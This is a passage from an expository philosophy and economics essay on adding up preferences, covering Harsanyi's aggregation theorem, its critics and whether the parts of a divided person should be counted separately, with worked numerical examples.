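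The choice between them can change which option wins. If only *x* and *y* are available in the kindergarten, the first version gives *x* a score of 4 and *y* a score of 1, so the fifth child dies. Under the second version, each child's scale also includes dying. If losing one toy lowers a child's score by 0.001 and a cure raises the fifth child's score by 1, *x* still scores 4 but *y* scores 4 × 0.999 + 1 = 4.996. The second version gives the better answer here, but someone has to decide what counts as possible. If Ben can imagine an extraordinarily good option that nobody else cares about, including it shrinks the differences between his other scores, so his ordinary wishes count for less.

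The equal-range rule treats everyone as having the same amount at stake between their best and worst options. This gives people an equal say, but it doesn't measure how strongly they want things. If one person mildly prefers tea to coffee, another desperately prefers freedom to prison, and those are the only options each cares about, both get a range of 1.

Another proposal is to give everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. Suppose Ana likes only the first of four restaurants and Ben likes only the third and fourth. If the restaurants they like get 1 and the others get 0, Ana's variance is 3/16 and Ben's is 4/16. To make both variances equal to 1, we multiply her numbers by about 2.31 and his by 2. The first restaurant now beats the third, although they would tie under the equal-range rule. This rule assumes that everyone has the same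 total influence and that a person who cares about fewer options can concentrate it on them. But the result depends on how we count the options. If the first restaurant opened an identical branch next door, Ana and Ben would each like two out of five, so their variances would be equal and the first and third restaurants would tie again.

Harsanyi wanted to compare people's actual satisfactions. He supposed that psychological laws determine how much satisfaction a person gets from a situation, given her upbringing, genes and experience. One function V(A, R), the same for everyone, would then give the utility of being in situation A with personal characteristics R. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Harsanyi admitted that we know little about V and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures.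 If a group claims to intensely enjoy abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may be unable to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. But he thought such difficulties were rare, and that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful.

On Harsanyi's account, an observer forms extended preferences by imagining herself with another person's circumstances and tastes. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that she can't do this if the other person has attributes she could not acquire without ceasing to be herself. She may also prefer one life for reasons other than well-being. She might choose to be an honest pauper over a rich swindler because swindling is wrong, even if the swindler is better off. Harsanyi also assumes that all observers would eventually agree. Adler instead asks what observers would want for each person out of sympathy, and allows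 them to disagree.

Both approaches compare how well people's lives go, but someone who wants to count preferences may need a different comparison. The nurse who volunteers for an epidemic ward knows that she would be better off at home, so we can learn little from her welfare in the two situations about how strongly she wants to go. Ng faces the same difficulty in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which defends comparisons based on the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. This provides a unit for happiness, but people also want things that would not make them happier.

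The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, does not require a common unit because it multiplies people's gains instead of adding their utilities. Each person's gain is her utility under a proposal minus her utility if the group fails to agree. Suppose Ana and Ben would each get 0 without an agreement. X and Y both score 0, because each leaves either Ana or Ben with nothing. A fair coin toss between X and Y scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the highest score of any lottery. Doubling Ben's numbers doubles every score, so the coin toss still ranks first.

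This violates the independence axiom, because X and Y are equally good, yet a lottery between them is better than either. It also makes the result depend on what happens if people fail to agree. If Ana could get 0.5 on her own, the best lottery would give X a three-quarters chance. That may be a reasonable prediction of how two people would bargain, but it favours Ana because she has a better alternative to agreement. An altruist who cares about both of them equally has no obvious reason to do that.

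Tomasik's rule doesn't require anyone to judge domino towers, but someone must still decide what it means for Dorothy's belief to be twice as strong as Chris's. Each of these methods involves a different judgement about what people are owed.

### Is the result utilitarian?

The economist Amartya Sen objected that, even with the weights in place, Harsanyi had shown only that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Those utilities come from people's choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they measure amounts of well-being, which is what Bentham wanted to add up.

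Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with two people who could have five units of well-being each, or ten for one and none for the other. A classical utilitarian is indifferent. But suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, so that she would refuse to trade what she has for an even chance of doubling it or losing it all. The equal split then has a total utility of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, against √10 ≈ 3.16 for the unequal one. In this case, adding utilities gives priority to those who are worse off.

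In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark (1991) added that even the linear form is a matter of convention. If we cube every person's utilities, the new numbers still rank all lotteries in the same order, but society's utility is no longer a weighted sum of them. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* makes a related point about holidays. Reasoning like Harsanyi's seems to prove that a trip's value is linear in its remoteness, but we can measure remoteness in kilometres or by the logarithm of kilometres, and the value can't be linear in both.

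Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by starting with a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. They assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that, if what people can get varies enough, her measure of each person's well-being must match that person's expected-utility scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who satisfies the conditions must therefore maximise a weighted sum of well-being as the utilitarian measures it. The weights can still be unequal, and a critic can deny that a utilitarian should extend her ranking to lotteries in this way.

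Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Sen and Weymark may be wrong to assume that "well-being" already referred to a definite quantity. Someone moving boxes can tell which is bigger by seeing which fits through the door. But if she calls one "twice the size" of another, she could mean twice the height, the area of a side or the volume. Early utilitarians may have been equally vague about amounts of well-being, in which case Harsanyi was free to make the idea precise by using gambles.

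Preference utilitarians can answer Sen's objection more easily, because they want to add up the satisfaction of preferences rather than well-being. But they face a similar question about the strength of a preference. A timid person and a bold person may want the same promotion equally badly and still accept different odds to get it. Arrow and Rawls argued that such attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. If there is a better way to measure how much someone wants something, the theorem gives us no reason to add up the numbers derived from gambles. If there isn't, Greaves's reply works for preferences as well.

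### Fairness

Suppose Ana and Ben need the same kidney equally badly, and the survival of each counts for 1. Giving it to either of them produces a total of 1, and tossing a coin has an expected total of 1. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that in cases like this tossing a coin is better, because it gives both people a chance. If so, society's preferences should not satisfy the independence axiom.

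One can reply that the coin toss changes the outcome. Receiving a kidney after a fair draw is different from receiving it through favouritism, and Ana and Ben may both care about the difference. This reply suits a preference view particularly well, since people have preferences about how others make decisions. But it is less convincing if Ana and Ben care only about the kidney and nobody will ever learn how the doctor chose. Diamond's supporters will still want the doctor to toss a coin, while someone who wants only to satisfy preferences has no reason to want this. The reply also needs a limit on which differences count, because an axiom excludes nothing if we can redescribe the outcomes whenever we dislike its result.

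The coin tosses in the proof raise another worry about equality. In the first toss, Ana and Ben either both get something they like or both get coconuts. In the second, one of them always does better than the other. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first toss, although neither Ana nor Ben has any reason to, so she must reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. But if the aim is to give people what they want, it is hard to see why her objection to inequality should override Ana and Ben's indifference. Whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss is a separate moral question.

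### When people disagree about the facts

The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probability to each event. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90 per cent and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent. They can make a bet that transfers one unit of utility from the loser to the winner. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so strong Pareto implies that society should prefer that they bet. But if their utilities have equal weight, the gain and the loss cancel whatever the weather, and society should be indifferent.

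Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that the conflict is general. As Peitler and Schlag summarise his result, society cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility with probabilities of its own. Later economists have weakened one requirement or the other. One reason to weaken the Pareto condition, given by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, is that people are the authority on their own tastes but not on the weather. Ana and Ben agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong, so a well-informed helper need not give their agreement much weight.

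Andrew Critch, a researcher in artificial intelligence, worked out in 2017 what happens if one keeps the Pareto condition. He considered a machine that acts over time for several people with different beliefs, and asked which plans are efficient, meaning that no other plan looks better to one of them and at least as good to the rest. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and the machine must choose one action for rain and another for dry weather. By Ana's reckoning, the action for rain matters with probability 0.9, and by Ben's with probability 0.1. The part of the weighted sum that depends on it is therefore:

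½ × 0.9 × u(Ana) + ½ × 0.1 × u(Ben)

The machine should give Ana's wishes nine times as much weight as Ben's if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. In general, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, so power gradually moves to whoever predicts best. By contrast, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that under Harsanyi's conditions the weights are the same in every state of the world.

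Critch's arrangement is a sensible contract, because Ana and Ben each expect to be right and so would both agree to it in advance. It is much less appealing as a principle of impartial concern, because a person's need for food or shelter does not become less important when she misjudges the weather. Someone who wants to count everyone's preferences equally therefore has a reason to keep the weights fixed and give up the requirement to follow every unanimous choice.

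### Incomplete preferences

People often can't say which of two options they prefer, or how much. We can represent this by giving a person several utility functions and saying that she prefers one option to another only if all of them agree. Suppose all of Ana's utility functions rank X above Y, by amounts ranging from 0.2 to 1 on the common scale, and Ben prefers Y to X by 0.6. X has the higher total if Ana's preference is 1, but Y does if it is 0.2. So society can't rank the two options, even though Ana and Ben each can.

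Preferences can still be added when they are incomplete. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem without requiring preferences to be complete or continuous, or assuming that we can compare people. For a finite population, the result is still expected total utility, but the utilities may be more complicated objects than single numbers. Éric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon had studied how to aggregate sets of utility functions, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) develops rules that respect some kinds of unanimous agreement that their rules overlook.

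Such a ranking can still guide action if it has a best option or several tied for best. In Ana and Ben's case it has neither. If the two options were tied, the slightest improvement to X would make X better, but here a small improvement still leaves it unclear which is better. Someone who has to choose must either accept that both options are permissible or find a reason outside the sum to choose one.

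### Preferences about the total

All these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone adds them up. Suppose every resident of a city is a saint who wants only what the city as a whole wants. If the city's utility W is the average of its residents' utilities, and each resident's utility is W, the equation becomes W = W. Every ranking satisfies it, so the saints' preferences give no guidance. Two polite friends have the same problem when each wants to see whichever film the other wants to see.

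If a single resident has a wish of her own, with utility *v*, the average in a city of *n* people becomes:

W = ((*n* − 1)W + *v*) / *n*

The solution is W = *v*, so one person's wish determines everything. That may be acceptable, since nobody else wants anything different. Adding instead of averaging gives W = (*n* − 1)W + *v*, so W = −*v*/(*n* − 2). In any city of more than two people, the total would then have the opposite sign to the only independent wish.

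Less saintly people can produce the same absurdity. Suppose each of *n* people has wishes of her own, *v*ᵢ, and also cares about the total to a small degree *c*. Her utility is *v*ᵢ + *c*W, and adding everyone's gives:

W = Σ*v*ᵢ / (1 − *nc*)

With 1,000 people and *c* = 0.0005, the denominator is 0.5, and the total ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of people's own wishes. With *c* = 0.01, the denominator is −9 and the ranking is reversed. When people care about the total, their concern raises it, which gives them more to care about. If *nc* is 1 or more, these additions have no finite sum, so the reversed ranking doesn't show that people secretly want the opposite.

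The obvious remedy is to count only the *v*ᵢ. These can still include concern for others. Bob's wish that Sally should have pleasure creates no circle, because her pleasure doesn't depend on the sum. A wish that everyone's preferences should be satisfied does depend on it, but leaving that wish out doesn't change the ranking when the equation works properly. The target then no longer counts every preference, though, and a saint who wants only that everyone's preferences be satisfied might object that it ignores her wish.

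A man who wants his own life to go badly presents another difficulty. Suppose he feels guilty about something he did and wants to be poor, ill and lonely. This preference is consistent, because he could be all three. Now suppose we say that a person's life goes well to the extent that his preferences are satisfied, and this man wants only that his life go badly in that sense. His only preference is then that his preferences go unsatisfied, which is contradictory because it would be satisfied only if it were unsatisfied.

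Allowing degrees of satisfaction partly solves the problem. If *s* is how fully the world satisfies the man's wish, from 0 to 1, and he wishes for *s* to be low, then *s* = 1 − *s*, so *s* = ½. But he gets that score whatever anyone does, so his wish can't help a planner choose between options. If only complete failure would satisfy him at all, no score is consistent.

A planner could exclude wishes about whether wishes are satisfied, such as the saints', and still count many other preferences about preferences. The smoker who wishes she had no craving wants a change in her own mind, which a drug or a good therapist might bring about. The guilty man's wish for poverty would also count, even if the planner would rather refuse it.

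## What are the parts of a person whose preferences might be counted?

Counting a smoker's craving separately from her resolution to quit assumes that they belong to two parts of her, and that each part prefers some states of the world to others. Philosophers and scientists have looked for such parts in people's inner conflicts and in the workings of the brain. Others have inferred them from patterns of choice that no single utility function could produce.

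### Motives in conflict

Plato's *Republic* contains an early argument that a person has distinct parts. Plato assumes that the same thing can't do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. A thirsty man who refuses to drink both wants the drink and rejects it. Plato concludes that one part of him, appetite, wants to drink, and another part, reason, forbids it. He adds a third part, spirit, which accounts for anger and shame. His example is Leontius, who longed to look at some corpses and was disgusted with himself. When Leontius gave in, he ran up to the bodies and cursed his own eyes. Plato infers that his anger must have come from a different part of him than the desire it opposed.

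It is hard to know when to stop dividing a person into parts. Someone can crave a pungent cheese for its taste and recoil from its smell, which would seem to split appetite in two. Plato could answer that the person wants the cheese in one respect and rejects it in another, so there is no contradiction and no need for another part. But the same answer could apply to the thirsty man, who may want the drink because it is wet and refuse it because it is bad for him.

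The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides people by the timing of the rewards they pursue. On his account, delay reduces the value of a reward along a curve that is steepest near the present:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures the chooser's impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a woman can have either a reward of 60 on day 10 or a reward of 100 on day 12. On day 0 the rewards are worth 60/11 ≈ 5.5 and 100/13 ≈ 7.7 to her, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 they are worth 60 and 100/3 ≈ 33, so she takes the smaller one. Ainslie describes such a person as having interests that compete to control her behaviour. Her long-term interest often has to prevail while the temptation is still distant.

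Even some pigeons restrain themselves in this way. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, ten pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once, or leave it alone and get more food later. Most of them pecked on over 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then offered a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the immediate food from being offered. Three of the pigeons consistently pecked the early key, but left it alone when it had no such effect. A single formula for V predicts both the early choice and the later one, so the experiment doesn't show that a pigeon contains two interests.

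The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people who struggle to control themselves behave as if they had two selves, one who wants healthy lungs and another who loves tobacco. One of his examples is a woman who asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth, even if she later begs for it. The two selves are usually in control at different times, so they can't bargain with each other. Schelling's "as if" is important because we could equally describe the woman as a single person whose preferences change when the pain starts.

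### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found better evidence of separate components by studying how animals react to food. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, and human babies make similar faces. Berridge and his colleagues delivered solutions into rats' mouths through a thin tube, so the rats could taste them without having to seek them out. They measured liking by counting these reactions on slow-motion video. They measured wanting separately, by how much an animal ate or how eagerly it went to get food.

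In 1989 many neuroscientists believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and two colleagues tested this that year by destroying almost all the dopamine-carrying nerve fibres in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding, yet they reacted to the taste of sugar as positively as before. Conversely, in a 2003 study, mice with a mutation that gave them about 70 per cent more dopamine ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer pauses than normal mice, but did not show more signs of enjoying it.

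Liking has its own chemistry. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into rats' brains, at a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. The rats then showed more pleasure at the taste of sugar. Injecting the same drug into nearby tissue made rats eat more without enjoying the taste more.

Animals can even want something they have never liked. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to give them an intense appetite for salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, although they had found every squirt so far disgusting.

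These experiments show that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems, because researchers can change one without much changing the other. They don't show that either system has preferences. Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull triggered by cues such as the sight of food, which can conflict with a person's considered desire for a goal. This pull may make whatever is present more attractive rather than rank possible worlds as an agent would. The facial reactions don't prove pleasure either, since rats still lick their lips at sugar after surgeons have disconnected most of the brain above the brainstem.

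### A committee with vetoes

One can also infer a person's components from their choices, without examining the brain. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, gives the example of a diner who prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. The diner won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. He still refuses when someone adds an olive to the pizza on offer, although he likes olives. If he were simply indifferent between the two pizzas, the olive would break the tie, so no single utility function fits his behaviour.

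A committee of two can behave exactly like the diner if both members must agree to every swap. One member cares about pepperoni and the other about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each member accepts a swap unless it lowers his number. So both will give up plain cheese for anything else, but one of them always vetoes a swap between pepperoni and mushroom. Adding olives doesn't change this if they raise each member's number only a little.

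Committees of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences don't go round in a circle. If the agent won't swap two options in either direction, there is always a complete ranking that agrees with all the agent's preferences and puts the first option above the second, and another that puts the second above the first. Two members, one with each ranking, will block the swap both ways. A committee with two such members for every such pair behaves just as the agent does.

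The method also works for preferences that depend on history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. A committee can then represent her preferences among the new states.

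Real people sometimes behave like the diner. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered each group a swap. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had, although students who could choose freely between the two were almost evenly divided. Economists usually explain the result by loss aversion, a tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. That explanation needs only one agent per student, though we could also imagine a mug-lover and a chocolate-lover inside each student, each able to veto a swap.

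Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with such preferences, because nobody could exploit the committee and it wasted nothing. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author argued that he had been wrong. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may be stuck with mushroom, which both like less than pepperoni.

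A contract could help them both. Suppose John and David each agree to give up their veto in return for the other doing the same, and over many evenings this turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, so the net effect is to replace ten mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. John's total rises by 10 × (3 − 2) = 10 and David's by 10 × (2 − 1) = 10. If one kind of swap would otherwise happen more often, they can use a weighted coin to decide whether each veto lapses. The contract also completes their joint preferences, so that the pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

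So the committee can still represent incomplete preferences, but its members have a reason to become more like a single agent. *Why Not Subagents?* offers this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous one, and notes several gaps. John and David may not find terms that suit them both if they expect different offers. They also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they planned ahead throughout, they could choose a sequence of swaps that no other sequence beats for both of them, while still disagreeing about which topping is best.

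### Choosing in a circle

Vetoes produce stubbornness, while majority voting among components can produce circles. The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by several criteria can have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. To test the idea, he asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe the candidates:

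| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. A student who always chooses the winner on two of the three criteria will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the same kind of circle that Ana, Ben and Cleo produced when they voted on the park, the library and the pool. Seventeen students chose this way. The other 45 ranked the candidates without a circle, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

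Seventeen circles is about what chance would produce. Three choices between two candidates can form eight patterns, two of which are circles, so students who tossed a coin for each choice would produce 15 or 16 circles on average. But about half of those would run from A to C to B, while all 17 of May's ran the other way, as majority voting predicts. The chance of 17 coin-toss circles all running that way is 1 in 131,072.

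This rules out random choice, but not every rival explanation. A student who cares only about intelligence will choose A over B, B over C and A over C. If she switches to C in the last choice because C is both richer and better looking, she produces the same circle. Students who rank by looks or wealth also produce it if they switch once, when comparing their highest and lowest candidates. The choices were also hypothetical. Even if the 17 students did take a kind of vote among criteria for comparing partners, it isn't obvious that a criterion such as wealth has preferences.

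Circular preferences can also arise without a vote, when one person follows a single rule. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss an employer who chooses the more intelligent of two applicants, unless their IQ scores differ by less than three points, in which case he chooses the more experienced. Suppose three applicants have scores of 115, 117 and 119, with seven, three and no years of experience. He will choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

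### Many ways to divide the same person

We can infer little about the pizza committee's members from its behaviour. If we replaced them with two people who like both toppings and disagree only about which is better, the committee would make the same swaps. Adding a second pepperoni member who always agrees with the first wouldn't change the swaps either, because a veto has the same effect however many people share it. But if the numbers in the table were on a common scale, the extra member would change a component-level count from a tie to 2 to 1 for pepperoni over mushroom. We could exclude the extra member by requiring the smallest possible committee, but we still wouldn't know which two members to choose.

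The rule for combining components is also uncertain. If intelligence, looks and wealth each had a veto, May's students would not have shown circular preferences and would have kept whichever candidate they already had. An observer who sees circular preferences or a refusal to swap must therefore guess both the components and the rule for combining them.

The order in which we group a person's concerns can also change the answer. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, gives the example of someone who must appoint a professor from two applicants, A and B. Three advisers each say which applicant is better on three kinds of merit:

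| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Adviser's overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | A | B | A | A |
| Adviser 2 | A | A | B | A |
| Adviser 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority on this merit | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favour A, but B wins on two of the three merits. Nurmi concludes that the person making the appointment may reasonably have no preference between them. The same conflict could arise within someone choosing between two jobs. Her ambition, loyalty and fear would be the advisers, and pay, colleagues and location would be the merits. Job A wins by two to one if we count her motives as her parts, but job B wins by two to one if we instead count her concerns about each feature.

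Realists about parts can reply that we don't have to rely on behaviour. When a toxin stops rats eating without affecting their reactions to sugar, we learn something that we couldn't learn from their choices alone. Wentworth expects that a complete map of a human brain would reveal several separate processes that each pursue a goal and negotiate with the others. He conjectures that evolution favours this committee-like arrangement because, unlike most other designs, it can usually change slightly and still avoid going in wasteful circles. This is speculation, but neuroscience could eventually support or undermine it because it is a claim about what is inside the head.

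Even a perfect map of a person's parts would not settle what size of part to count. Some psychotherapists work with subpersonalities that resemble whole people, with memories, fears and plans. Most of the agents in Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) are too simple to be said to think. Tomasik's groups of neurons, which promote one action or another, lie somewhere between the two. A subpersonality may have preferences, but if it is so much like a person, its own parts may have preferences too.

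A description of a part can also be useful without identifying an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was accurate and helped predict the program's moves, but no line of code contained that goal. Dennett thought such descriptions could be true because they pick out real patterns in behaviour. By his generous standard, a craving may count as having a desire if it reliably explains what a smoker does. Someone who requires a part to rank many different states of the world will want more evidence, such as whether the craving favours one cigarette now over two tomorrow.

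### The whole person

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the agent is the whole person, not any of her parts. In a 1989 essay, she points out that a person has only one body and so must settle on one thing to do, however many impulses she has. When a person deliberates, she regards herself as something over and above her desires that chooses which of them to act on. If her strongest desire simply caused her to move, the movement would be something that happened in her rather than something she did.

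Korsgaard develops this idea in *Self-Constitution* (2009) through Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. Some citizens may call for a war, but the city goes to war only if it decides to do so under its constitution. Similarly, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to accept it and spirit carries out the decision. A person makes herself an agent by governing herself in this way. Korsgaard rejects the picture of reason and appetite as two fighters, because whichever one won, its victory would not be the person's own action. On this account, the smoker's craving gives her an incentive to smoke, which she can accept or refuse as a reason, rather than expressing the preference of a second agent.

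A realist can object that the need to act together doesn't show that the parts want nothing. A town council can pass only one budget, even when its councillors want different ones. Korsgaard's defenders can reply that councillors can act on their own wishes outside the council, while a craving can act only through the person who has it. But a completely paralysed man can't act on his wishes either, and he clearly has preferences.

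Korsgaard's account also has to explain the smoker who smokes while sincerely judging that she shouldn't. Korsgaard allows that people can be more or less unified, and that someone who governs herself badly still acts, though defectively. If so, identifying preferences is a problem for a person-level count as well as a component-level one, because the less unified a person is, the harder it is to say which preference to record as hers.

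## Does counting the parts give the same answer as counting the person?

Tomasik, who compares the brain to an electorate, thinks it usually makes little difference whether we count a person's parts or the person. Suppose a tired man stays up to reply to a comment online because 55 of the votes in his brain are for replying and 45 are for going to bed. An observer can record a single preference with a strength of 10, since the man's brain has already done the subtraction, or she can record the votes on each side, subtract them herself and also get 10.

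The size of the electorate matters as well as the margin. Tomasik compares pulling a hand out of scalding water to an election in a very big country, because so many neurons send strong signals. Winning 55 per cent of 10,000 votes gives a lead of 1,000, ten times the largest lead possible with 100 votes. So a woman torn about emigrating may have much more at stake than a man who picks tea over coffee without hesitating, and both ways of counting can reflect this.

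### Three people with divided minds

Tomasik's arithmetic is correct for one person choosing between two options. With several people, the answer depends on what we carry over from each person into the total. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have 100 equally strong parts each, and must choose together between X and Y:

| | Parts for X | Parts for Y | One vote per person | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
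| Ana | 55 | 45 | X | 10 for X |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | Y | 100 for Y |
| Cal | 55 | 45 | X | 10 for X |
| Total | 110 | 190 | X wins, 2 to 1 | Y wins by 80 |

If each person contributes one preference at full strength, X wins. If we count the parts directly, Y wins by 190 to 110. If we add up each person's net strength, Y wins by 100 − 10 − 10 = 80, the same margin as 190 − 110. These last two methods always agree because the order in which we add and subtract makes no difference.

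Giving each person a single full-strength vote is like electing a parliament by districts. A party can win two districts 55 to 45, lose the third 100 to 0, and take two of the three seats with 110 of the 300 votes. The 45 votes for Y in Ana's district have no effect, and the 100 in Ben's have no more effect than 51 would. With many districts, a party can win a majority of seats with just over a quarter of the votes, by getting just over half the votes in just over half the districts and none elsewhere.

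So Tomasik is right about a person-level count that keeps the strength of each preference, but wrong about one that discards it, as some serious proposals do. The equal-range rule, for example, scores each person's options from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so Ana, Ben and Cal get one full vote each if X and Y are the only options. Someone might defend this as fair to Ana and Cal, who may be divided because they can see what is good about Y, while Ben has never considered X. Counting net strength would then give the most influence to the most single-minded person. But if Ana's parts really would lose almost as much from X as they would gain, someone who wants to satisfy preferences can't easily ignore the loss.

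### When the brain does not add

The two counts can disagree even about one person, if her brain doesn't simply add up what her parts want. Suppose Ana can also choose a compromise, Z, which gives every part 80 per cent of what it would get from its favourite. If her parts vote between X and Z, the 55 that prefer X win. But if each part's favourite is worth 1 to it and its least favourite is worth 0, X totals 55 and Z totals 100 × 0.8 = 80. A person-level count that follows Ana's choice will therefore favour X, while a component-level count will favour Z.

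Tomasik uses an extreme case of this kind to answer an objection to preference utilitarianism. In his example, a pig's one overriding desire is to be brutally tortured, and the desire grows stronger during the agony. Satisfying that desire seems monstrous. But perhaps the pig's emotional system recoils from the torture, and the signal is reversed before it reaches the motivational system, which controls behaviour. If the emotional system sends 90 units of aversion and the motivational system receives 90 units of attraction, the pig will seek out torture, although almost everything in it that feels the torture wants it to stop. Tomasik calls this a "rigged election" and would side with the parts that want the torture to stop.

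This answer is attractive, but it depends on knowing which parts of a person are entitled to vote. Tomasik allows that a system unconnected with pleasure or pain may override the feelings, and that we might favour it if it seems to be a legitimate voter rather than "voter fraud". For example, a monk's religious commitment overrides his hunger during a fast. Someone who thinks only feelings should vote will call this fraud, while the monk will say that his commitment is the part of him that matters most. We can't tell who is right from the brain's wiring alone, so anyone counting the parts has to make a judgement about the person that the count was supposed to replace.

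### How many votes does each person get?

Ana, Ben and Cal had 100 parts each. Suppose instead that Ben has only ten, all of which favour Y. X then wins by 110 votes to 100 (45 + 45 + 10), although Ben is just as wholehearted as before. If every part can add at most 1 to an option's score, a person with *n* parts can add at most *n*. People with more parts therefore have more influence, and so do people who are *described* as having more parts. If one therapist identified twelve subpersonalities in a client and another sorted the same client's motives into three, the first would give him four times as many votes.

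The obvious remedy is to give everyone the same total weight. Let *u*ᵢₖ be the utility of an outcome for part *k* of person *i*, and let *w*ᵢₖ be that part's weight. The total is then:

W = Σᵢ Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ*u*ᵢₖ, with Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ = 1 for every person *i*

The inner sum is a weighted average of what one person's parts want. If we call it *U*ᵢ, the formula becomes W = Σᵢ *U*ᵢ, which is a sum over people. The parts still matter, because they determine how strongly each person favours an option. Ben's ten parts now have a weight of one tenth each, so he contributes 1 to Y, while Ana and Cal each contribute a net 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 to X. Y wins by 0.8. But nothing about the parts explains why each of Ben's should have ten times the weight of each of Ana's, so the reason must be that Ana and Ben are each one person and people count equally.

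Even if every person gets the same total weight, we also have to decide how to divide it among her parts. If a smoker's craving and her resolution to quit are equally strong and each gets half the weight, they tie. If we instead count the resolution as two parts, a fear of cancer and a wish to save money, and give all three parts equal weight, quitting wins by two thirds to one third.

We could require new parts to share the weight of the part they replace. A formula used by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, makes this easy for exact copies. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. To combine several agents, they raise each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiply the results, and rescale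 them so that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. The weights themselves also add up to 1. If we replace an agent of weight β with two copies of weight β/2, nothing changes, because

P^(β/2) × P^(β/2) = P^β

But the fear of cancer and the wish to save money are distinct, since a cheap cigarette would satisfy the wish without easing the fear. We would still need to decide whether they are two aspects of one concern, which should share its weight, or two concerns that should each have their own.

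One might also question whether a person's parts should share one person's weight. Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, argues that someone's day self and night self can be separate units of moral concern, even if they are continuous in body, mind and life story, because questions of justice can arise between them. Suppose the night self drinks and the day self has the hangover. If Sebo is right, it is unclear why the two selves together should count for no more than Ben, who is the same day and night. But giving each self a full weight brings back the original problem that people gain influence by being divided.

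### Larger brains and nested minds

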